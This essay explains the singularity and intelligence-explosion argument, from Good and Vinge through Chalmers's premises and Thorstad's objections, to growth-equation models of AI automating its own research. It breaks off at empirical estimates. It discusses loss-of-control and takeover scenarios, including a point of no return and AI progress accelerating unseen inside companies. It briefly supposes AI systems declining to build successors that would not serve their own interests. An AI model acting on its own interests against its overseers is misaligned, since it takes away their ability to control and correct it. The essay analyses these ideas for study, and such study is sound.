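# The Singularity Argument and the Worry That a Rapid AI Takeoff Will Be Recognised Too Late

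## What the singularity, the intelligence explosion and takeoff mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which machines overtake people at invention, and after which people can no longer predict or steer what happens to them. The argument for it starts from the premise that building an AI system is intellectual work. If AI systems become good enough to take over that work, each system can help build a better successor, which can then do the same job faster or better. Progress in AI may then speed up further progress, and researchers call this acceleration an intelligence explosion.

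A second claim, often made alongside this one, is that most people will believe in a rapid acceleration only when its effects are already catastrophic, and that prevention will by then be impossible. The claim is about whether governments, company boards and the public will accept what is happening while they can still change it. The acceleration itself could start before any catastrophe, with AI progress speeding up for months inside a few companies while nothing looks wrong from outside.

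Either claim could be true without the other, since people might notice a sharp acceleration in good time or react late even to gradual progress. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives a reason to consider them together. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he argues that self-improving AI could make each new model a much larger jump over the last, and society would then lose its chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. It could also speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and to society's ability to understand and respond.

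### Where the terms come from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's, and he gave the subject a single sentence, without mentioning machines more intelligent than people.

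Von Neumann came closer to the later idea in his work on self-reproducing machines, which he began in the late 1940s. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes this work at length. He proposed that complexity has a critical size, below which a machine can build only simpler machines. Above that size, construction can become "explosive", because each machine can produce others more complex and more capable than itself. Von Neumann never defined the critical size exactly, and he was writing about reproduction rather than intelligence.

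The British statistician I. J. Good applied that kind of chain to thought. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He thought it would lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

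Six years later, Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the paper that most later writers cite. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many retellings omit this condition, though Vinge (1993) reproduces it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, which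 counts against his sense of timing but not against his reasoning about design. Philosophers have since broken that reasoning into premises and disputed them one at a time.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, combined Ulam's word with Good's mechanism. In an interview preserved in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he said he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared the resulting transition to the centre of a black hole, which no observer can see into. He also complained that it had become impossible to write realistic stories set more than a century ahead, unless a nuclear war held back progress in the meantime.

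Vinge gave a fuller statement in his 1993 essay, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected the event within thirty years. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for three decades, so Vinge gave specific dates and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. If he was wrong, he wrote, computer hardware would stop improving at its old rate because nobody could automate the complex design work behind it, and people would probably remember the period as a golden age.

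Vinge expected the idea of the singularity to become commonplace as the event drew near, but he thought the event itself "may still be a great surprise", perhaps even to the researchers who triggered it. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been inert and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. This is weaker than the claim that people will believe only after a catastrophe. Vinge's researchers would be surprised because a small last step has a large effect, and he doesn't say they would ignore a warning. He was more pessimistic about what a warning could achieve, arguing that every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage that a government which forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

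The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a wide public, with a different emphasis. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006) he called the Singularity a future period in which technology changes so fast and so thoroughly that it irreversibly alters human life. He based his case on long exponential trends in information technology. The first chapter of his best-known book, *The Singularity Is Near*, says that growth rates will remain finite, though they will look vertical to people whose brains have no technological enhancement. Kurzweil expected many people to gain such enhancement by merging with their machines.

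### Three ideas under one name

By 2007, "singularity" had so many meanings that Yudkowsky (2007), an early theorist of AI risk, sorted its users into three schools. He identified a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, is that technological advances speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change the near future will bring. The strong form of the claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to predict when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive.

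Yudkowsky traces the "event horizon" sense of the singularity to Vinge. On this view, human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and a future shaped by better minds would differ in kind from anything people have known. The strong version adds that nobody can predict that future at all, just as nobody can know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing at its level. The example does not fully support this claim, because a spectator who cannot guess a single move may still correctly predict who will win.

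The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good. Minds make technology, so if technology produces better minds, those minds can make better technology, including still better minds. The strong version of the claim is that this process would work like a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement would lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process reached physical limits far above human ability.

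Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, but the strong ones contradict each other. For example, anyone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, denies both that prediction fails at that point and that progress speeds up once the new minds take over the research. His classification is a little unfair to Vinge, whose 1993 essay contains the feedback loop as well as the horizon. In the later interview, Vinge said that this loop was where he differed from von Neumann, and that for him the fundamental cause was that technology "creates something that is smarter than human".

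Only the intelligence explosion supports the claim that AI progress may become self-accelerating in the way that worries people. The idea of the singularity as steady acceleration doesn't require self-improving machines, and the idea of it as an event horizon is about what people will be unable to know afterwards. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop, and people can examine parts of it beforehand, such as how much of the research AI systems do, how much better each new system is, and how long the next one takes to build.

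### The vocabulary

**Artificial general intelligence** (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. **Superintelligence** is an AI system far better than the best humans at almost all of that work. Within superintelligence, Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong" superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. He suggested that speed alone may not turn the first into the second, since a thousand years of a dog's thinking might never add up to one human insight. But speed alone could matter a lot for the feedback loop, because a researcher of ordinary talent who worked a hundred times faster would be formidable.

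**Recursive self-improvement** is a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Some writers reserve the term for something close to what the name suggests, a program that rewrites itself in isolation. Zhang and colleagues adopt a scale with three levels. At the lowest, a program changes its own code without getting better at anything. At the second, it gets better at its tasks inside a fixed framework, with diminishing returns. At the highest, it improves its capacity to improve, and they judge that no system in use has convincingly reached this level. Ord uses the term far more broadly. He includes cases where people still do almost all the work, where the AI builds a separate successor instead of altering itself, and where the gains soon run out. The broad usage is better for asking when a loop begins to matter, because human involvement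 can shrink gradually. But because it covers such weak cases, the presence of recursive self-improvement in this sense proves very little by itself.

An **intelligence explosion** is an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, which happens if the loop is strong. **Takeoff** is the transition from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI or, for some writers, to the point where AI transforms the world. Two people who disagree about whether takeoff will be fast may therefore have different endpoints in mind.

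The **point of no return** is the moment after which human decisions can no longer prevent a catastrophic outcome, whether or not anyone has noticed. A ship heading for an iceberg reaches it some time before the collision, when even full rudder can't turn the ship in time. The lookout may shout before or after that moment. According to the claim about late recognition, people will notice the danger from AI, or at least believe the warnings, only after the point of no return.

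Other writers use the phrase differently. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In *Will AI kill us all* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, a sceptic, reads the event horizon as a point of no return, meaning the building of a system that can improve itself autonomously. But building such a system need not coincide with the point of no return. A company might still be able to switch it off, and people might lose control of a system that never improved itself.

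### How people build AI, and what AI contributes

A modern AI model is a neural network, a huge set of adjustable numbers. Training means feeding the network data, measuring how far its output is from a target, and adjusting the numbers to reduce the error, repeatedly, on thousands of specialised chips. A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, and later stages of training reward good answers and penalise bad ones. Researchers look for improvements to the network's design, data or training method. They code a change, test it on a small model, and use the results to decide whether to keep it. Only the changes they keep go into the expensive full-size training run. Computing power limits the whole process, because experiments, training runs and paying customers all need the same chips. "AI doing AI research" means that AI systems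 take over steps in this sequence: writing the code, running and fixing experiments, interpreting the results, and eventually choosing what to try next.

Chips are a product of research and industry, so the feedback loop can extend beyond software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop probably comes first and runs fastest, since it needs only new training runs, and the production loop comes last, since it needs new factories. If the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion alone, software and better chip designs together might still cause one.

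AI systems were contributing to their own development well before 2026. Ord cites work from 2016 in which AI found better methods for training neural networks, and work from 2022 in which it found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's running time. By 2026 AI systems were also helping to write the code for new models and running experiments to improve them. Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote most of its new code. The forecasting newsletter Telling the Future concluded in the autumn of 2026 that AI may be close to improving itself without human supervision.

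Klainerman disagrees. He grants that some systems now improve parts of the machinery through which they learn, but he argues that none of this comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. One of the self-improving systems he cites, the Darwin Gödel Machine, modifies its own coding software, tests the changes on programming problems, and can become better at making further changes. He expects the improvements that need new ideas to remain human work for the foreseeable future. The experiments that Zhang and colleagues review give him some support. Language models that revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they often make their reasoning worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine also depends on tests that people designed.

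These results are evidence against a model improving itself using only its own judgment. They are weaker evidence about an AI company, where every experiment returns a measured result and researchers discard the bad ideas. By late 2026, AI was doing some of the research work at such companies, but the full improvement loop still required people.

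## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good's ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it could design a machine better than itself, and Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from this.

Good's definition establishes only the first step. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more capable than they are, that machine builds one 5 percent more capable than itself, and the gain keeps halving with each generation. Each machine is smarter than its designer, as Good said it would be, but none is ever more than about 21 percent more capable than people. If the gain stayed at 10 percent, the forty-ninth machine would be over a hundred times as capable as people. Good gave no reason to expect steady gains rather than shrinking ones.

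He also compared the machine with individual people, but large teams build AI systems. A machine could be better than any single engineer at a company without being better than all of them working together. Running many copies of the machine might close that gap, but this is a further assumption.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split the argument into premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong:

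1. There will be human-level AI, before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI beyond human level, soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI beyond human level, there will be superintelligence, soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be superintelligence, before too long, absent defeaters.

Human-level AI here means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI beyond human level is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Chalmers defines superintelligence as AI at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to end the research. Chalmers avoided defining a defeater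 as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

Chalmers gives two arguments for expecting human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts follow laws, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

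Some critics deny that a computer could match the brain. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes, since the argument doesn't require AI to run on a conventional computer. The philosopher John Searle argued that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers replies that intelligence can be measured by behaviour alone for the purposes of the argument, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

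A subtler objection to the evolutionary argument comes from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that intelligent life may have been extremely unlikely to evolve, and that anyone who wonders about its origin must live somewhere it did. Its existence on Earth is therefore poor evidence that it is easy to produce. In a 2012 reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers took this seriously enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rely mainly on brain emulation. He allowed about a century for simulating the brain's cells and connections, another for its remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings, but admitted that such estimates "are not science".

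Chalmers's argument for the step beyond human level relies on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If engineers reach human-level AI by an extendible method, they'll soon be able to extend it beyond that level. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because improving the process does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks much more promising, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train the system for longer.

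Chalmers can't rule out that human intelligence happens to lie at a limit, either of what is possible or of what people can build, but he considers this an unlikely coincidence. A more specific doubt about present methods is that a language model that only imitates human writing might level off near the ability of the writers. This is less of a worry in later training, where engineers can reward any answer that passes a check, including one no person would have found. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. That is probably true, but the step needs only a small extension. As Chalmers replied, more intelligent systems could then look for new methods.

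### The proportionality thesis

Getting from there to superintelligence requires Good's chain of machines, which Chalmers sets up as a mathematical induction. The first machine that is more intelligent than its creator exceeds that creator by some amount, δ. If every machine in the series can build another that exceeds it by at least δ, and enough steps of that size add up to superintelligence, the series eventually reaches superintelligence.

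The supposition depends on the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the **proportionality thesis**. If one designer is 10 percent more intelligent than another, the best system it can build must be at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best system the other can build. The thesis would only have to hold for one type of system over the number of generations needed, perhaps a hundred.

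Chalmers considers diminishing returns, as in the series that stalls at 21 percent, perhaps the most serious threat to the thesis. He replies briefly that even among people, fairly small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what they design. He compares the computing pioneer Alan Turing, whose work led to a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. He adds that designers can sometimes see a better, quite different kind of design and move straight to it, so they need not improve a system by small steps until they get stuck.

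This is weak support for a claim on which so much depends, as a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed with a parody. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a teaching activity, a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers thinks the parody probably fails at the proportionality thesis, because a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and the human brain limits what any pupil can become. A defender of Good therefore has to explain why designing AI is different. One plausible difference is that a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has, while an AI designer can replace the machinery.

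The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose each machine scores 10 percent higher than the last on some measure. On the logarithm of that measure, the same machines improve by a fixed amount each time, so the percentage gain shrinks with every generation. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. He restricts it to scales that fit our ordinary sense of what counts as far more intelligent, though people have little practice applying that sense to machines.

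He argues that even if the thesis is false and AI cannot become much cleverer than people, it could still become much faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Such a being would be so far ahead of us that it hardly matters whether it counts as a superintelligence.

### Without a single measure of intelligence

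All this assumes that intelligence is one thing that people and machines can have more or less of. Many psychologists accept a general factor behind human test scores, but critics regard it as a statistical artefact. Even if it links abilities in people, it may not link them in machines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett added that any measure people devise will be biased towards human concerns. Chalmers replied that an explosion in something people care about would still matter enormously.

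His main answer is to replace the word "intelligence" in the argument with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is a capacity people care about, which rises when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning.

In his notation, G(x) is the amount of the capacity that system x has, and G′(x) is the largest amount that x could give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying, starting from people, under two conditions:

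- G′(people) is greater than G(people), so people can build something better than themselves.
- Whenever system a has more G than system b, the ratio G′(a)/G′(b) is at least as large as G(a)/G(b).

Suppose people can build a machine with δ times their own G, where δ is greater than one. By the second condition, the best system this machine can build has at least δ times the G of the best system people can build. The second machine can therefore have at least δ² times human G, the third δ³, and the nth δⁿ. A hundredfold increase takes log 100 / log δ generations.

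The derivation is valid, so the dispute is over whether any real capacity meets the second condition and what else improves along with G. Chalmers suspects that scientific ability would rise with design ability more readily than happiness or wisdom would. But H does not have to rise in the designers themselves, since a brilliant but miserable designer could still know how to create happy systems.

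### Obstacles and defeaters

An explosion therefore needs a self-amplifying capacity, a link from that capacity to others that matter, and systems that use the capacities they have. Chalmers calls it a structural obstacle if no capacity amplifies itself, and a correlation obstacle if one does but no capacity that matters increases with it. He reserves the term "defeater" for something that keeps an existing capacity from being used.

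A defeater may be situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop because they run short of something such as energy, though he expects the available energy to last for many generations of AI. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) thought the most serious problem for the argument was that human life may end long before anyone creates a singularity. Chalmers could accept this, since his conclusion applies only if there are no defeaters.

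Other defeaters are motivational. People may not want to build such systems, or governments may prevent it. The AI systems may also decline to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they see that successors would not serve their interests. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, but he is not confident that there will be any. When he discussed this at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not block the research, because a foreign power might then build such systems first.

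The argument sets aside, among other things, the possibility that people will decide to stop, so it cannot show that an explosion is inevitable.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction in 2007, and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he turned the comparison into a question about investment. An AI system produces mental work, and its owners, or the system itself, can use that work to add computing power, build faster computers or improve algorithms, all of which lead to more mental work. The question is how large this return is, and whether it stays large when the system reinvests it.

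Yudkowsky's illustration is the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team achieved in Chicago in December 1942. Whether the reaction in a reactor, or "pile", grows or dies away depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. If k is below one, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after twenty-eight minutes. The growth was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out with a delay. With the same k but no delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could keep control because he understood this in advance, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands improvements in AI nearly as well.

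He uses k as a metaphor to sort the positions people take:

| Return on reinvestment | Reason for expecting it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k below one | Each further gain costs exponentially more computing power | AI improves a little and stalls |
| k slightly above one | AI joins an economy that already reinvests its discoveries | Growth speeds up gradually across the whole world |
| k well above one, with quick returns | AI can improve its own hardware and algorithms, which people could never do with their brains | One system pulls far ahead in a short time |

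In the pessimistic case, an AI system that puts in w units of work gets back only log(w), so 1,000 units return about 6.908. If the system adds that to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets back 6.915, and every later round returns the same amount. Human evolution offers rough evidence on the other side. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce. Yudkowsky calls this version of the point "incredibly oversimplified", and natural selection is also a poor guide to how hard engineering is.

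The investment framing improves on the proportionality thesis in one respect, by counting more inputs. Chalmers treats the designer's intelligence as the only input to a better design, while Yudkowsky also counts chips and time. He expects a rational investor to choose whichever improvement takes the least investment and to work around obstacles where possible. This framing lets people try to estimate k, though Yudkowsky did not offer a value.

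### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) makes the fullest philosophical case against the argument. He disputes the hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. All five of his objections are to the argument's last step, from AI beyond human level to superintelligence.

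He first argues that sustained growth of this kind is rare, so the hypothesis starts out improbable and needs strong evidence. This counts against the whole amplification premise, though less against Chalmers's slow version than against a takeoff in days. A hundredfold increase in thirty years would satisfy Chalmers's "within decades" and requires growth of about 17 percent a year. By some measures, computer chips improved faster than that for half a century.

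One objection to the proportionality thesis is that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so each new one takes more effort. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI does not help, because the problems themselves are harder, whoever works on them. This is a good reason to expect each unit of research to achieve less. Whether total progress slows also depends on how fast the amount of research grows, so the argument needs numbers for both.

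Bottlenecks are a reason to doubt that superintelligence would arrive "soon". If a process has ten steps that take equal time and engineers can speed up nine of them without limit, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Better AI still needs chips, factories and electricity, and these take time. Thorstad says in his summary that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion, but his reasoning mostly shows that a bottleneck would slow it down. A slower process could still reach superintelligence, unless the bottleneck is permanent.

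Physical constraints could be permanent. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, energy and capital are finite, and any route to better AI will eventually meet such limits. Chalmers classes a shortage of resources as a situational defeater and a physical ceiling on intelligence as a structural obstacle. He and Thorstad agree that limits exist but disagree about how far away they are. Thorstad's examples mostly concern chips, and they provide little evidence about how much better the software could become.

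His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best chips grew 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If better hardware were the only source of progress, these results would refute the proportionality thesis. But they again depend on the scale used to measure performance. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means expected odds of about ten to one and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one, so linear growth in the rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning. It's not obvious which is the better measure of ability.

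Thorstad's objection to Chalmers's Turing example is stronger. The example comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and a single early case can't show that gains will persist through many generations. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and the machines he designed could not design anything.

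For the sake of argument, Thorstad accepts that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence. He allows that early research often brings constant or rising returns. He also writes that diminishing returns may pose no severe threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, so his argument is compatible with AI moderately beyond the human level. He does not claim that an explosion is impossible. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a working paper with the same title (Thorstad 2022), but "undersupported" in the published article.

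Other sceptics appeal to the historical record. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, pointed out that sixty years after Good's paper nobody had observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement. Under the argument, however, an explosion should follow only after machines become better designers than people, so its absence before then is weak evidence either way.

Defenders mainly respond by defending a weaker claim. In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author distinguish strong and weak versions of the hypothesis, and argue that the weak one is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. They also try to support the strong growth assumptions with evidence from machine learning. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another philosophical assessment of the recent criticism, similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs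 are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change what AI can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad and the defenders disagree fairly little about this narrower claim.

Davidson and his co-author assume that twice the computing power gives roughly twice as many AI researchers. When they presented the paper online, one reader objected that identical copies would share the same blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement between people with different backgrounds. The co-author replied that a company hiring more people has to settle for weaker candidates, while every copy of an imaginary star engineer called Ava would be as good as the original and could retrain in a new field. The reader accepted this for a few copies but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to become a "groupthink factory". The assumption is therefore safer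 for a small research team than for a workforce of millions.

### A superhuman coder with poor research judgment

The premises are easiest to assess for a machine that is good at everything. They are harder to assess for a system that is superhuman at coding and mathematics but poor at choosing research questions. Such a system would solve a well-defined problem faster than any person, but when choosing what to work on, it would waste months on ideas that an experienced scientist would reject.

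Good's argument does not apply to this system, since it does not surpass people at every intellectual activity. In Chalmers's first version, it is unclear whether the system counts as human-level AI, as something beyond that, or as neither, because that depends on how much weight one gives to judgment. Even if the system does not count as human-level AI, the argument could still apply, since Chalmers notes that a self-improving series could in principle start from a system well below human level, provided that the system can design a better one.

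Self-amplification is the premise that fails. Let G be coding ability. People have built a system with more of it than they have, so the first of Chalmers's two conditions holds. The second requires that a system ten times better at coding can also build systems at least ten times better at coding. This condition fails because someone has to decide which changes to the training method are worth trying, and the system is bad at that. If people make those decisions, and the decisions used to take a tenth of research time, perfect coding makes research at most ten times faster. If they took half the time, it makes research at most twice as fast. In either case, research speeds up once and then continues at the new pace.

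Good judgment matters less when testing a bad idea takes few resources. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives a simple model of this trade-off. A researcher picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random, with chance r of finding a productive idea. The chance that any one test is productive is then β + (1 − β)r. If one idea in ten is productive, a good chooser with β = 0.9 succeeds in 91 percent of tests and a poor chooser with β = 0.1 succeeds in 19 percent, which makes the good chooser nearly five times as efficient.

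Luuk keeps the time per test the same for both. If superhuman coding instead cut the poor chooser's time per test to a tenth, the poor chooser would reach a productive idea in about half the time the good chooser needs. If the delay comes from waiting for chips or a laboratory result, coding skill can't shorten it, and the advantage of good judgment remains. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser took about 95 times as long to finish in a slow physical setting as in a fast digital one. These results come from artificial landscapes of ideas, not real AI systems. The model also has researchers choose from a fixed pool of ideas, so it doesn't cover someone inventing a new one.

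The conclusion could also hold if the system learned judgment. Chalmers's argument allows for this, because G only has to improve the ability to create systems with the missing capacity. A superhuman coder might build the tools to train a system that is better at choosing research questions. Training that system would be harder than training a coder, because a program can be tested in seconds, whereas it may take months to find out whether a research question was a good choice. For the superhuman coder, the argument supports a limited acceleration, and it would need a further premise about judgment to reach superintelligence.

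### Date, speed and outcome

The premises don't give a date. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. Those were his personal estimates, and the argument doesn't depend on either.

The induction also sets no limit on how long each generation takes. Suppose every machine builds a proportionately better successor but takes twice as long as its own designer did. If the first successor takes a year, ten of them take 1,023 years. To make the later steps quick, Chalmers separately assumes that advanced AI will run on much faster hardware than the human brain. In the extreme case, intelligence and speed both grow, and each machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and twice as fast. The successors then arrive after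 two years, one year, six months and so on, so an infinite number of generations fits into four years. Chalmers acknowledges that the laws of physics would stop the series well before that.

Whether the outcome would be good or bad depends on what the resulting systems value and what they can do. Chalmers lists both a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race among the possible results. Yudkowsky, who is much more worried than Chalmers, wrote that even a very fast takeoff is not necessarily a bad thing, "nor inevitably a good one". To get from an intelligence explosion to a catastrophe, Bostrom and Yudkowsky add premises about the systems' goals, and a critic can reject those premises while accepting every step of Good's argument.

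## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

AI systems that help with AI research speed it up, but the remaining problems get harder. An intelligence explosion requires the speedup to outweigh the added difficulty. Several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation economists already had for economic growth, because economies have also kept growing by putting more and more researchers onto increasingly difficult problems.

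### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995. For AI software, it takes this form:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency. If researchers learn to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, A doubles. L is the amount of research labour, δ is the productivity of one researcher, and dA/dt is how fast A rises.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, some of them work on the same idea or wait for each other's results, so economists usually put λ below 1. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 62 percent.

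The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which was one of Thorstad's objections to the argument. If β is 0, a team of constant size raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. For any β above 0, percentage growth slows unless L rises, so companies that rely on human researchers have to keep hiring to maintain the same growth rate.

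If AI systems can do all of the research, L is the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run, so L = C · A, where C is the computing power set aside for them. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers.

This workforce could be far larger than the thousands of human researchers that frontier companies employ. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The calculation assumes that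 an expert-level AI system would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

Substituting C · A for L gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If the number of chips stays fixed, the exponent on A determines the shape of the growth. Ord uses the letter r for this exponent, 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β. Here, p is the exponent and r is the ratio, which is the **returns to research effort**. Both are above 1 when λ is greater than β, equal to 1 when λ equals β, and below 1 when λ is smaller.

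If the ratio r is 2, doubling the total research effort eventually doubles software efficiency twice. In a fully automated company, every doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. If r is above 1, this workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the workforce falls behind and progress slows.

### A worked example

The percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 4 × 2^(β−λ) months.

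| λ − β | p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 13 percent shorter | 1.1 months | 23 months |
| 0 | 1 | the same length | 4 months | 40 months |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 15 percent longer | 14 months | 81 months |

The totals in the first and last rows are sums of geometric series. In the first row, each doubling takes 0.871 times as long as the one before, so ten doublings take 4 × (1 − 0.871^10) / (1 − 0.871), or about 23 months.

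Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Even in the bottom row, this takes less than seven years, so a feedback loop that fades can still produce a lot of progress. In the top row, the infinitely many doublings after the tenth would all happen in less than eight more months. A would reach infinity about 31 months after the start, which is the singularity in the mathematical sense.

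The ratio r shows whether progress accelerates, but not how fast. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, r is 1.25 and ten doublings take 23 months. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, r is still 1.25, but ten doublings take 30 months because the difference between the exponents is 0.1 instead of 0.2.

### Estimates of the returns

The most widely used estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill looked at computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. For each field, they measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with existing estimates of how fast the software had improved.

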